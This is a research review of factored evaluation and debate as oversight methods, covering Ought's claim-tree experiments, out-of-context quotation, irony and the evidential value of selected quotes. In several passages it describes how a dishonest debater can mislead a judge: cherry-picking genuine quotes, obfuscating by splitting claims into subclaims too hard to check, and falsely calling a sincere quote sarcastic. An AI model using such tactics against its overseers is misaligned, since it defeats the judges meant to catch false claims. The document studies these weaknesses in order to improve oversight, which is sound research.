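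An overly specific subclaim can lead to the rejection of a true claim even if every judge judges correctly. Suppose the main claim is that a reviewer praises an actor, and the expert supports it with the subclaim that the reviewer considers the performance the best of the actor's career. If the quote contains only ordinary praise, judges should reject the subclaim. Under the rule, this means rejecting the main claim too, although it is true and the quote supports it.

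Requiring every step to pass makes more sense when the subclaims are parts of the main claim than when they are reasons to believe it. *VeriTrail* (2025), a system for checking model-written text against its sources, uses the example of a claim that a company bought two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare. That claim is false if the company didn't make those purchases or made them for another reason. Ought's subclaims were reasons to believe the main claim, and a true claim can have a bad reason among several good ones. The judge of the main claim had to assume that all the subclaims were true, so nobody considered whether the good reasons would have been enough on their own.

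### Later tests

The researchers planned to improve the design, but Ought (2020) reported that it had wrapped up its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and moved on to Elicit, then a tool for forecasters. In an August 2022 question-and-answer session, Ought said its early findings had "seemed brittle and highly dependent on assumptions about the task". When an experiment failed, the team could not easily tell whether the method was at fault or the task was a poor test of it.

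The film-review experiment involved people and no machine learning (Evans 2020, *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*). Nobody appears to have published a repeat since, with people or with models, in which separate judges each see one step with a few short quotes and rebuttals. Later studies have tested parts of the idea, usually with checkers who can see much more of the source text.

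Splitting a judgment into parts can make people agree more. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) had raters check summaries of science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. When raters scored a whole summary from 1 to 100, the scores for the same summary had an average standard deviation of 18.5 points. When raters marked each clause as faithful to the story or not, and the researchers averaged the marks, the standard deviation was 6.8. For summaries of medical papers, it fell from 11.8 to 7.3. The story comparison is harder to interpret because the whole-summary scores came from an earlier project with different raters.

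Averaging also accounts for some of the improvement. Two raters who object to different clauses can still give a summary the same overall score, whereas under Ought's rule a single rejected step decides the verdict. Averaging also saved Krishna and colleagues work, because marking a random half of the clauses ranked the summaries almost as marking all of them did. Under Ought's rule, skipping half of the steps could miss the only bad one. The raters could read the source text, and highlighting relevant sentences for them helped only when a summary was mostly correct or stayed close to the original wording, possibly because a false clause may have no matching sentence to highlight.

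When language models do the checking, the benefit of checking claims separately seems to depend on how capable the model is. In *Factored Verification*, George and Stuhlmüller (2023) split each summary into claims, had a model check each claim against the source, and multiplied the resulting probabilities. ChatGPT gave only yes or no for each claim, so one "no" reduced the product to zero, just as one failed step did in Ought's rule. It judged 71.2% of summaries correctly when it checked each claim separately and 63.3% when it listed and checked them all in one go. GPT-4 judged 76.2% correctly with separate checks and 75.5% when it reasoned about the whole summary.

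*MiniCheck* (2024) also found that dividing claims into two to four facts and requiring the source to support all of them made almost no difference for GPT-4. Results were mixed for models specialised in fact-checking. *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation* (2026) had newer models grade work by answering 22 questions. Claude Haiku 4.5's agreement with experts rose from 0.340 to 0.416 when it answered each question in a separate call. The stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not clearly improve, apparently because they could already handle all 22 questions together.

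The evidence given with each part matters too. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 claims from Twitter into 1,169 subclaims. People labelled each subclaim and marked the passages in news articles that settled it. A model then judged the original claims, except those never settled as true or false.

| What the model received | F1 for the original claims |
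|---|---|
| The claim and all its evidence | 56.4 |
| Subclaims with correct labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 58.7 |
| Subclaims with correct labels, each with its own passages | 62.7 |
| Subclaims with no labels, each with its own passages | 54.9 |
| Subclaims with labels predicted by the model, each with its own passages | 59.6 |
| Subclaims with labels predicted by the model, all the evidence repeated for each | 43.4 |

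The best result required matching passages and correct labels, and the labels revealed part of the answer. Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting a claim helps only when each part has its own evidence and the verdicts on the parts are reliable. Ought's trees had quotes chosen for each subclaim, but the judges disagreed widely, which suggests that their verdicts were not reliable.

Akhter and colleagues also argue that a checker does less harm if it marks uncertain subclaims as "unverified" than if it guesses. A second model labelled subclaims much less accurately (45.8 against 56.9) but answered "unverified" more often, and its labels led to nearly the same final score, 58.4. This is weak evidence because that score had a standard deviation of 12 points between runs. Dividing a claim badly can also reduce accuracy. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that a model became less accurate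 when claims about numbers were split into yes-or-no questions, mainly because some of the questions led it to focus on side issues.

*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) comes closer to Ought's claim trees. Its models look for limitations that a scientific paper does not mention. One model proposes a limitation and supports it with a quote from the paper, another defends the paper, and a moderator can ask for a more specific follow-up claim. The system stops after one level of follow-ups because further levels found few additional limitations and substantially reduced precision. Finding unmentioned limitations is a different task from checking a given claim, but the result is another reason to doubt that deeper trees will be more accurate.

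Recent theory tries to avoid judging every step. If each claim splits into q parts and this happens d times, a complete check must examine qᵈ claims at the bottom of the tree, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) looks for ways to skip most of them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses a different problem, where a debater splits an easy question into subclaims so hard that the opponent cannot find the false one. In its procedure, the opponent only has to give each subclaim a probability, and the first debater uses those probabilities to choose which subclaim they examine next.

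## How can a genuine quote support a false claim?

A genuine quote can support a false claim because a judge who sees only the quote has less evidence than someone who has read the whole text. The quote can make the claim look likely while the rest of the text makes it very unlikely. Ought noticed this pattern in its film-review experiment and described it with two conditional probabilities:

P(S | q) > 0.6

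P(S | q, t) < 0.1

Here S is the false claim, q is a short quote and t is the full text of the review. The first line means that someone who has seen only the quote should think the claim more than 60% likely to be true. The second means that after reading the whole review, the same person should think it less than 10% likely. Both lines can hold because a probability depends on the evidence available. A judge who answers 65% after reading the quote may have reasoned correctly and still lean towards a false claim.

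### How the rest of the text outweighs a quote

The calculation is easiest with odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose the judge starts at even odds, and the quote is twice as likely to appear in the review if the claim is true. The odds rise to 2 to 1, a 67% probability. The review also contains three scattered details, each three times as likely to appear if the claim is false, so each divides the odds by three.

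| What the judge has seen | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| The quote | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| The quote and one detail | 2 to 3 | 40% |
| The quote and two details | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| The quote and all three details | 2 to 27 | 7% |

A reader of the whole review ends at 7%, but if the rebuttal has room for only one detail, the judge stays at 40%. With the settings that worked best for Ought, a step failed only if roughly its lowest judgment was 23% or less, so a step would pass if every judge put it at 40%.

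Dividing by three each time assumes that the quote and the details are independent given whether the claim is true. Among reviews for which the claim is false, for example, finding one detail must not make the others more likely. But details in real reviews often overlap. If a review mentions that a character has a degree, and later that she remembers her graduation, the second remark adds almost no evidence. If three details all repeated one fact, even someone who read the whole review would still give the claim a 40% chance of being true, and a rebuttal that quoted just one of the details would bring a reader to the same 40%.

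Under Ought's two limits, the odds that the claim is true start above 1.5 and end below 1/9, so the rest of the review must be more than 13.5 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. The expert who wrote the rebuttal had to find evidence that strong in 200 characters of a review that might run to 5,000. Sometimes a quote of about 300 characters would have been enough, but in other cases the evidence was spread through the whole review.

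*What's Left Unsaid* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar comparison to label news previews. The researchers compare what a reader would conclude from a headline and its picture, such as what happened and who was responsible, with what the reader would conclude from the full context. A preview counts as misleading if the context substantially revises or overturns the first conclusion, but not if it only adds detail. Two language models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled the previews separately and agreed on more than 84% of them. The researchers kept only the previews the models agreed on, which removes many of the borderline cases.

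### What a short quote can leave out

*Quoting Out of Context*, from The Fallacy Files, points out that the shorter a passage is, the more its meaning depends on its surroundings. The missing context can be of several kinds, some much easier to supply than others.

A genuine quote can support a false claim when it leaves out the context that would settle the meaning of an ambiguous word. In Ought's experiment, a false claim stated that a film featured a group of high-school activists. Its supporting quotes were "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". The reviewer was using "kids" and "brats" to describe immature adults in their twenties. Remarks elsewhere in the review suggest this, including one that a member of the group has graduated from college, but Ought found them hard to condense into a short quote. A rebuttal about the graduate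 would also not establish how old the others are.

The two quotes share the same ambiguity, so the second may add little or no support for the claim. A reviewer who finds a group of adults childish might well call them both "kids" and "brats". A judge who started at 50% and treated the quotes as independent, each twice as likely if the claim were true, would reach 80%. If the second quote adds nothing, the judge should stay at the 67% reached after the first.

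Words such as "this" and "it" cause a similar problem when they refer to something outside the quote. *Wrenching from Context* (Walton and Macagno, 2009) discusses an internet user who quoted the biologist Thomas Huxley as writing "This is … all that is essential to Agnosticism", followed by Huxley's next sentence, about a doctrine that agnostics reject. The user concluded that agnosticism consists only of rejecting that doctrine. In the original, "this" refers to a principle Huxley had just stated, that people should not claim to be certain of something without evidence that justifies the certainty. The words on either side of the ellipsis appear in the same order in Huxley's text, so this part of the quote would pass the matching rule Zhang and colleagues used for medical answers.

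A short quote can also hide who holds the view it expresses. During the 1996 U.S. presidential campaign, a Republican press aide quoted Al Gore as saying "there is no proven link between smoking and lung cancer". Gore had said those words in a 1992 television interview, but he was describing what some tobacco company scientists would claim "with a straight face". He went on to say that smoking does cause lung cancer. Walton and Macagno treat this as a model case of wrenching from context, because the quote attributes to Gore the opposite of his position.

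This mistake is easier to make with fiction, because a sentence in a story may come from the narrator or from a character who is lying or misinformed. For example, a debater used Blote's line about the "assembly area" as evidence that a prison was a factory. A quote limit adds to the problem because the words that identify the speaker count toward it, and a debater who wants the line to pass as fact has a reason to cut them.

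Sometimes the missing context is a qualification a few words away. On 10 March 2003, before the invasion of Iraq, Jacques Chirac said, "My position is that, regardless of the circumstances, France will vote 'no'". Some American media ended the quote there, which made his policy sound permanent. In the rest of the sentence, Chirac gave his reason, which was that France considered "this evening" that there were no grounds for war. He was discussing a particular vote, and by "circumstances" he meant things like how other Security Council members would vote.

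Film advertisements often use such cuts. In 1995, New Line Cinema promoted the thriller *Se7en* with the words "a small masterpiece" from Owen Gleiberman's review in *Entertainment Weekly*. Gleiberman was praising the opening credits and gave the film as a whole a B−. An opponent can expose a quote like this with little extra text, because the same sentence names what is being praised. Little more is needed for an invented review in Walton and Macagno's article, which calls a play "the best play I've seen all year" and then adds, in a sentence of only 50 characters, that the reviewer has seen no other.

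Whether such an omission would mislead a judge depends on the claim. When President Lyndon Johnson signed a health research bill in 1965, he quoted Thomas Jefferson as believing that the care of human life and happiness was the only legitimate object of good government. Jefferson had written "and not their destruction" after "happiness", and was talking about keeping the peace. Walton and Macagno accept that Johnson distorted the remark but hesitate to call the distortion a fallacy. The full sentence hardly affects the claim that Jefferson thought governments should care for human life, but it weakens the claim that he was arguing for spending on health.

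A quote may also be true of the wrong time, place or person. A line from the start of a story saying that a character intends to leave home is poor evidence of what she does at the end. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on questions they could answer without any passage, after adding a true passage of this kind. One question was about California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, and the misleading passage correctly gave the wage for a year later. Across six models, the models gave the wrong answer suggested by the passage in 29.3% of cases. This fell to 0.9% when they were also given the passage with the right answer.

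Each misleading passage stated its own date, place or subject, so the models could have rejected it without more context. But when Wang and colleagues asked directly whether such passages applied to the question, the models recognised only 62.4% of them as not applying. The models were fairly small (8 to 32 billion parameters) and had to answer with a single letter without reasoning first, so the figures probably understate what stronger models can do. The almost complete recovery also depended on a passage that contained the right answer, so it is less reassuring about stories in which the evidence against a claim is scattered.

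The hardest context to supply is a gap, because no sentence in the text marks it. Another false claim in Ought's experiment was that a reviewer was glad that a film's *political statement* had reached the world although China had banned the film. Four subclaims supported it:

- The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about how to interpret Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism.
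- The reviewer describes the political controversy over its reception.
- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

The subclaims are about politics and about excitement. None of them states that the politics caused the excitement, although that is easy to assume. The reviewer wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. The expert who wrote the rebuttal could not point out the missing connection, because rebuttals could contain only quotes. A quote praising the film's art would have helped somewhat, but it would not have ruled out that the reviewer was also glad about the politics.

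The banned film example fits Ought's formula less well than the "kids" and "brats" example does. A judge needed more of the review to learn what those words meant, but could see that the subclaims about the film gave no reason for the reviewer's excitement just by comparing them with the claim. A judge can catch a claim that goes further than its quote in the same way.

### The false claims that Ought's judges accepted

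Ought looked for the causes of the false claims its judges had accepted. Under its rule, a step passed if the 25th percentile of its judgments was above 50%. Ought found five causes, and most of the claims had more than one.

| Cause | Accepted false claims it affected |
|---|---|
| Judges did not notice that part of a claim or subclaim had no evidence | 8 |
| Individual steps were too complex | 8 |
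| The evidence was ambiguous or figurative, and so hard to rebut and judge | 3 |
| The main claim was not necessarily false | 3 |
| The rebuttal quotes were poorly chosen | 2 |

These causes account for nine accepted false claims, but Ought's precision and accuracy figures imply eight. With nine, precision would be 12/21, or 0.57, instead of the reported 0.60, and accuracy would be 28/49, also 0.57, instead of 0.59. Perhaps the weakest step of one claim scored exactly 50%, and Ought counted it as a pass in one analysis and a failure in the other.

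Seven of the nine claims had both missing evidence and complex steps. Only three had ambiguous or figurative wording, the cause that the formula describes. In this small sample, judges overlooked missing evidence more often than they misunderstood a phrase they could see. Including the three claims that may not have been false makes the judges look slightly worse than they were, since accepting an arguably true claim is hardly an error.

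The table cannot show how much each cause increased the risk of a wrong verdict. Ought assigned the causes after the experiment and published them only for the false claims that the judges accepted. If the false claims that the judges rejected had equally complex steps, complexity does not explain why the judges accepted the others.

### What is a chosen quote worth?

In a debate or a claim tree, people pick quotes that help their case. Searching a long text for such quotes makes finding a misleading one likely. Suppose a story has 200 passages, and each has a 1% chance of seeming to support a particular false claim. If the passages are independent, the chance that none does is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. An advocate who searches the whole story will find at least one such passage about 87% of the time.

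An average story in the debates run by Michael and colleagues can be divided into 200 passages of about 140 characters, each short enough for a debater to quote in full. Longer texts give an advocate more passages to choose from. A novel of average length in the NoCha benchmark has nearly 4,000 passages of that size. If each had only a 0.1% chance of seeming to support a false claim, an advocate would find one that did about 98% of the time.

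Suppose each passage in the story has a 5% chance of seeming to support the claim if the claim is true, and a 1% chance if it is false. If the judge picks a passage at random and it seems to support the claim, the odds that the claim is true rise fivefold, so a judge who started at 50% should move to 83%.

If an advocate searches the story and supplies the same passage, the judge learns only that the story contains at least one such passage. That is almost certain if the claim is true (1 − 0.95²⁰⁰ is more than 99.99%), but it is also 87% likely if the claim is false. The odds that the claim is true rise by a factor of only 1.15, so a judge who started at 50% should move to 54%.

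In general, if a text has n passages, and each seems to support the claim with probability a when the claim is true and b when it is false, the odds should rise by this factor:

[1 − (1 − a)ⁿ] / [1 − (1 − b)ⁿ]

For a single passage, this ratio is a/b, the ordinary strength of the evidence. As n grows, it approaches 1, the value at which the judge learns nothing from a supporting quote.

An exceptionally clear quote loses much less of its value. Suppose each point in the story has a 0.5% chance of containing a passage that states the claim outright if the claim is true, and a 0.005% chance if it is false. An advocate would find such a passage 63% of the time for a true claim and 1% of the time for a false one. Seeing one raises the odds about 64-fold, so a judge who started at 50% should move to 98%. The quote's value depends on how likely it is that someone searching the whole text could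 find one *this good* if the claim were false.

A weak quote can even count against a claim. In the last example, an advocate fails to find a clear statement 37% of the time when the claim is true and 99% of the time when it is false. If the advocate offers only a vague quote, the judge's confidence in the claim should fall from 50% to 27%. This assumes that the advocate would have found and used a clear quote if one existed, and that vague quotes are equally easy to find whether the claim is true or false.

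Several quotes can also be stronger evidence than one. With the 5% and 1% chances used above, an advocate can find at least five supporting passages for about 97% of true claims but only 5% of false ones. A judge who sees five should raise their confidence in the claim to about 95%. This calculation assumes that the passages are independent, but quotes chosen to support the same mistake often aren't, as the "kids" and "brats" example shows.

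The discount applies even when the advocate is honest, since someone who sincerely believes a false claim will search for support in the same way. Walton and Macagno point out that lawyers routinely present only the evidence that favours their clients, and that in many disputes the other side is responsible for presenting the rest. They call a quote wrenched from context only if its meaning has changed. An opponent's quote can cancel out the advocate's. If exactly one of two answers is true, and advocates for both search equally well and each produce one ordinary supporting quote, the judge should return to 50%.

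Allowing only verified quotes stops advocates from inventing evidence, but may not make them much less persuasive. In *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*, Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025) reported a randomised experiment in which false information was no more persuasive than accurate but selectively framed information.

### Research on quoting out of context

Some researchers use the word *contextomy* for quoting out of context. The American journalist Milton Mayer coined it to describe the methods of Julius Streicher, editor of the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. Streicher printed passages from the Talmud that, when shortened, appeared to recommend greed and ritual murder. *Quoted Out of Context* (2005), by the communication researcher Matthew McGlone, calls contextomy a "common spin tactic".

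McGlone's work suggests that the effects of a misleading quote can linger after people have seen the original in context. Psychologists have found something similar with corrections to news stories. People who read that a fire was probably arson, and then that it was not, often keep relying on the arson explanation even when they remember the correction. The odds calculation assumes that a judge gives a rebuttal its full weight. If the judge does not, an estimate that should fall from 67% to 40% may stop somewhere in between, and the first quote will have too much influence even when the rebuttal is good.

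Newspapers also distort quotes by rewording them. Song, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning*, studied Korean articles with a quote in the headline. In one, a financial expert warned that the country might end up like Greece if it did not maintain its fiscal health. The headline put a different statement in quotation marks, that a debt crisis like Greece's was on the horizon, turning a conditional warning into a prediction.

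Journalism students labelled 1,600 such headlines and judged that 814 changed the speaker's meaning, while the rest only reworded the quote. In a trial on 200 articles, their agreement was 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect. So people who have the whole article can apparently agree on whether a headline distorts a quote, at least after two weeks of training. The best detection program of the time compared the headline quote with the most similar quote in the article, and reached an F1 of 0.77.

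These results are weak evidence about verified quotes, however, because Song and colleagues left out every headline whose quote appeared word for word in the article. They did so because string matching could identify those headlines without a trained model. But a word-for-word quote can still mislead, as the Gore quote did.

A newer benchmark, from *RCMN* (Yi, 2026), tests whether models can recognise what is missing when they see only a statement and a little background. It uses 2,216 public statements that fact-checkers had examined, most of them misleading. One post gave accurate figures showing that poverty fell under President Trump and rose under President Biden. It encouraged readers to credit or blame the presidents' policies, but gave too little weight to the pandemic and the temporary relief programmes that had affected the figures.

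GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the labels from the fact-checkers' evidence, and human reviewers checked them. Yi then gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol itself, only the statement and brief details such as the speaker, date and setting, and asked them to label the statement as "not misleading" or as misleading in one of six ways. The table shows F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1, for some of the categories.

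| Category | Range across five models | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted or selectively presented information | 0.09–0.46 | 0.46 |
| Genuine content placed in the wrong context | 0.12–0.52 | 0.51 |
| Words or actions attributed to the wrong source | 0.08–0.41 | 0.41 |
| Exaggeration or distorted numbers | 0.17–0.65 | 0.65 |
| Average over all seven categories | 0.17–0.52 | 0.52 |

The models were much better at predicting what a reader would take a statement to mean, and between 84% and 97% of their descriptions fully matched the reference. So they could usually tell what impression a statement would create, but they often couldn't tell whether it did so by leaving something out or by taking something out of context. The best model was better at identifying exaggeration than either of these, perhaps because a statement's wording alone can reveal it.

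The benchmark is a weaker test of whether a model can tell a misleading statement from a fair one, because only 63 of the statements were not misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol may also have had an advantage because it drafted the labels, although it scored only 0.28 on omitted information.

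## Why are irony, figurative language and implied meaning hard to settle with quotes?

Irony, figurative language and implied meaning are hard to settle with quotes because a sentence's wording often doesn't show whether the writer meant it literally. Readers work that out from the rest of the text, and sometimes from what they know about the writer. A judge who sees only the sentence has little reason to doubt its literal meaning. For example, one reviewer called adult activists "kids" and "brats", and a judge who saw only that quote could think the activists were children.

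A writer who uses irony says one thing and means roughly the opposite, often to mock someone. Figurative language is any wording that the writer does not mean literally, such as a metaphor or an exaggeration. Implied meaning, which philosophers call implicature, is what a writer conveys without stating it. The three overlap, since an ironic remark is also figurative and also implies something. These invented quotes from film reviews show how each could mislead a judge:

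| | Quote | False claim it seems to support | Rest of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | "The script has great faith in its audience." | The reviewer finds the script subtle. | The reviewer complains that the characters explain the plot four times. |
| Figurative language | "This is a family that is starving." | The film is about poverty. | The family sits through lavish dinners without speaking. |
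| Implied meaning | "The costumes are beautifully made." | The reviewer recommends the film. | The reviewer praises nothing else. |

Listeners often recognise figurative remarks because they are obviously false, but a judge who sees only a short quote may lack the context to tell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry gives the example of a truck driver stuck in a blizzard. When his dispatcher in sunny Denver asks about the weather where he is, he answers, "The weather's lovely." The dispatcher can't see the snow and may conclude that the truck will arrive on time. Tone of voice can also mark irony, but a printed quote doesn't convey it.

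Implied meaning can also depend on a question that the quote leaves out. In another example from the entry, a woman says, "I have to work." She means that she isn't going to a party if someone has just asked whether she is, but only that she is going to work if the question was about her plans for the day. A debater who quotes only her answer removes the evidence needed to tell which she meant.

Most praise in reviews is sincere, so the literal meaning is usually the better guess. Suppose 10% of sentences like the one about the script are ironic. Suppose also that the reviewer admires the script with 95% probability if the sentence is sincere, and 5% if it is ironic. A judge who sees only the quote should calculate:

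P(admires the script) = 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86

If the rest of the review raises the probability of irony to 90%, the same sum gives 14%. *(RSA)²* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues, 2025) uses a sum of this kind to model how listeners interpret remarks, with a term for each way of speaking, such as irony or exaggeration.

However, the 10% applies only to sentences picked at random. If a reviewer disliked a script, many of the sentences that seem to praise it may be ironic, and someone falsely arguing that the reviewer liked it will pick quotes from those.

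### What the surrounding text supplies

*The pragmatics of verbal irony* (Wilson, 2006) compares two accounts of irony that help to explain what a rebuttal would have to quote. On the echoic account, an ironic speaker repeats someone else's thought and silently rejects it. On the pretence account, the speaker pretends to assert something and expects the audience to see through the pretence.

Suppose the director had told an interviewer that he trusts his audience, and the reviewer was mocking him. On the echoic account, a good rebuttal would quote the review's mention of the interview, because it shows whose opinion the reviewer is repeating. On the pretence account, it would quote the complaint that the characters explain the plot, because nobody who had noticed this could sincerely praise the script's faith in its audience.

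An ironic remark often echoes an opinion that appears nowhere in the text, so a debater cannot quote that opinion as evidence of the irony. In *Irony and relevance*, Sperber and Wilson (1998) define an echo broadly enough to include thoughts that the speaker only imagines someone having. Critics of their account had objected that in many examples it is unclear what the speaker is echoing.

### How often people need context

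In *Humans Require Context to Infer Ironic Intent (so Computers Probably do, too)*, Wallace, Choe and colleagues (2014) measured how often readers ask for context when judging irony. Three university students labelled every sentence in 3,020 Reddit comments as ironic or not. They could ask to see the surrounding discussion or the web page being discussed, but they had to guess without it first.

The students asked for context on 30% of comments on average, though one asked for 12% and another for 56%. The odds that at least one student asked for context were about 4.5 times as high for comments that any of them finally labelled ironic as for other comments.

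One comment began "Great idea on the talkathon Cruz" and added that Senator Ted Cruz had made the Republicans "look like the sane ones". All three students asked for context. The commenter had posted it in a forum for conservatives, which suggested sincere praise, but had repeatedly insulted Cruz in earlier comments. After seeing these, all three decided it was ironic. In a debate, a quote showing only that the comment appeared in a conservative forum would have supported the wrong answer.

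Readers without context don't necessarily take everything literally. The students made 1,948 guesses before seeing context, and in 40% of them they called the comment ironic. After seeing the context, they did so in 26%. They changed 489 answers, 383 of them from ironic to not ironic.

The students knew they were looking for irony, which probably made them suspicious, and these were the comments they already found doubtful. The figures also don't measure how often they took an ironic comment at face value without asking for context. Still, a judge who has been warned about irony may see it in sincere quotes. A dishonest debater could exploit this by calling an opponent's sincere quote sarcastic, which is hard to disprove from the quote alone.

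Nobody asked the commenters what they meant, so the final labels are only the students' opinions. The students agreed on 84% of sentences, but most sentences were not ironic, so much of that agreement would occur by chance. Their agreement was 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Does context help models recognise irony?

Wallace and colleagues also trained a simple program to detect irony from words and punctuation, and it made more mistakes on comments for which the students had wanted context. Karmaker (2025), in *Sarcasm Detection on Reddit Using Classical Machine Learning and Feature Engineering*, applied similarly old methods to Reddit replies without the comments they answered, and reached an F1 of about 0.57 for sarcastic replies. Without the earlier comment, a reply such as "Great job." could be praise or criticism. But Karmaker did not test the same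 programs with the missing comments, so the low score doesn't show how much context would have helped.

Language models got worse at detecting sarcasm when given more context in a study of German television. In *MuSaG*, Scott, Züfle and Niehues (2025) collected 214 short statements from four satirical shows and asked models which were sarcastic. Qwen3-8B, a small model that read transcripts, had an F1 of 83.3 on the statements alone. When it also received up to 15 seconds of preceding context, its score fell to 45.6, below the 52.2 expected from random answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which used sound and video, fell from 74.9 to 52.2 with the added context.

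Scott and colleagues suspect that the models lost track of which sentence they were supposed to judge. In one example, a statement with a sarcastic tone came just before a sincere one, and three of four models labelled the sincere one sarcastic. The people who supplied the correct labels had apparently seen only the statements, so a model could not score higher by noticing that context changed a statement's meaning. The result is therefore better evidence that extra text confuses small models than that context is unhelpful. A prompt that gives a judge model a longer quote should at least identify the disputed sentence.

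People can recognize some satire with little context. Readers who saw only the transcript of a single statement scored an F1 of 86.1. But the statements came from shows known for sarcasm, and the task was easier because it included only statements whose labels were unanimous.

A model may take an ironic remark literally even when the context makes the irony clear. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues tested this with 25 scenarios containing an ironic remark and 25 in which they changed the situation to make a remark sincere. In one ironic scenario, a teacher says of a new student who did badly in her entrance exam, "This one is really sharp." Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model, gave a 99% probability to the literal reading, that the student was smart. Across all scenarios, it gave the correct reading an average probability of 95% when the remark was sincere and 48% when it was ironic.

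Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues then had the model classify each remark as ironic or sincere before interpreting it. This raised the average for ironic remarks above 0.8 but lowered it to 0.77 for sincere ones, because the model labeled too many of them ironic. The overall average still rose from 0.73 to 0.85. However, half of the scenarios were ironic, and the method would do less well on a text where irony is rare. If the averages for each kind of remark stayed the same, taking 0.8 for ironic remarks with the extra step, a text with 10% ironic remarks would average about 0.77 with the step and 0.90 without it.

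Sometimes the context that matters is outside the source text. Wallace and colleagues give the example of a glowing review of *Twilight* by someone who usually reads Dostoevsky. The review is probably ironic, but only someone who knows the reviewer's tastes would suspect this. In *Beneath the Surface*, Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026) tested whether models could identify the historical events behind allegories. Allegories depend on subtext, which is meaning that a text implies but doesn't state. *Animal Farm*, for instance, criticises the Soviet Union under Stalin but mentions neither.

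Gemini 2.5 Pro interpreted 26% of the allegories correctly without help. When it was given information about the author and took on the role of a particular reader, it interpreted up to 73% correctly. A judge who may trust only quotes from the source text would not have that help. A debater could quote passages of *Animal Farm* that resemble events in Soviet history, but the judge would have to know the history to see the resemblance. These results are for a 2025 model, and newer models may need fewer hints.

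### Evidence spread over a passage

A writer can also convey an opinion through many details, none of which is persuasive alone. One of the reviews in Ought's experiment describes a film about Ruth, a decent woman who tolerates other people's hostility until she snaps. In one paragraph of the review, she puts up with an elderly racist at her nursing-home job, sits in traffic near a pickup truck pouring out black smoke, and meets a stranger in a bar who spoils the plot of her new book.

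Ought considered the paragraph positive overall, although no single sentence reveals much about the film's quality. The nearest thing to praise is a remark that the bar scene "will break the hearts of many regulars who read reviews", which is also a joke about spoilers. The paragraph is about 750 characters long, but Ought's judges at depth 1 saw at most 200 characters of supporting quotes, which is too few to fit even the first sentence.

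Ought expected larger claim trees to help with cases like this. An expert might add subclaims that the reviewer sympathises with Ruth and finds the scenes true to life. This would allow more quotes, but the subclaims would depend on the same faint evidence, and the judges would have to accept all of them.

Beth Barnes, an OpenAI researcher when Filan (2021) interviewed her about debate, ran into a similar problem in debates about a short story. She described it in a comment on *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (Bowman, 2022), a forum post about the first debates on QuALITY stories. If the evidence consists of many weak quotes, she wrote, an honest debater has to estimate how strong each one is and argue that they add to one another instead of repeating the same evidence.

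Suppose a debater has ten quotes, each 1.3 times as likely to appear in the text if the claim is true. If they are independent given whether the claim is true, they multiply even odds by 1.3¹⁰, or about 13.8, and the judge should move from 50% to 93%. If all ten repeat one point, they are worth no more than a single quote, and the judge should stop at 57%. The answer also depends on the strength of each quote:

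| How much likelier each quote is if the claim is true | Ten independent quotes | Five points, each made twice | One point, made ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 72% | 62% | 52% |
| 1.3 times | 93% | 79% | 57% |
| 1.5 times | 98% | 88% | 60% |

Probably no one can tell by reading a sentence whether it is 1.1 or 1.3 times as likely under one interpretation as under another. With one quote this hardly matters, because a judge who starts at 50% confidence ends at 52% or 57%. With ten independent quotes, the same error in each makes the difference between 72% and 93%.

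Showing whether the quotes overlap also takes space. Ten 100-character quotes would fill four 250-character turns before the debater had shown any of the text that connects them. The three incidents in the paragraph about Ruth are different events, but they may all be evidence of the same thing, the reviewer's sympathy for the character. Whether to count them once or three times depends on how often reviewers write sympathetically about characters in films they dislike, which no quote from the review can show.

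Factored evaluation has a further difficulty if each quote goes to a different judge, because no judge could tell whether the quotes repeat one another, even though each would be right to answer about 57%. Someone has to see all ten quotes together or get a reliable summary of how they are related.

### When readers cannot explain their reading

Barnes thought debates about subtext failed mainly because people often don't know why they think a text implies something. They start with expectations about what a text like this might mean, and adjust them in response to style and word choice. They can't justify those expectations by quoting the text, and they may not know which words changed their minds. So an honest debater can be right about the subtext but unable to find a quote that shows it. As a result, Barnes and her collaborators did not expect debate to work reliably on such questions.

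The argument can hold even if the evidence is in the text. If a single phrase created the implication, the debater might not know which one. The debater could look for it by removing sentences and asking new readers whether the implication is still there. This would work if only one sentence created the implication, but if several sentences each suggested it, removing one might change nothing.

Barnes guessed instead that the QuALITY debates had failed because they were too short. Each debater gave one argument and could not reply. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate in 2018, was more hopeful. He strongly suspected that debates with several turns could handle the QuALITY questions, although they might become complicated, and said that if they failed, it would significantly change his view of debate or of human reasoning.

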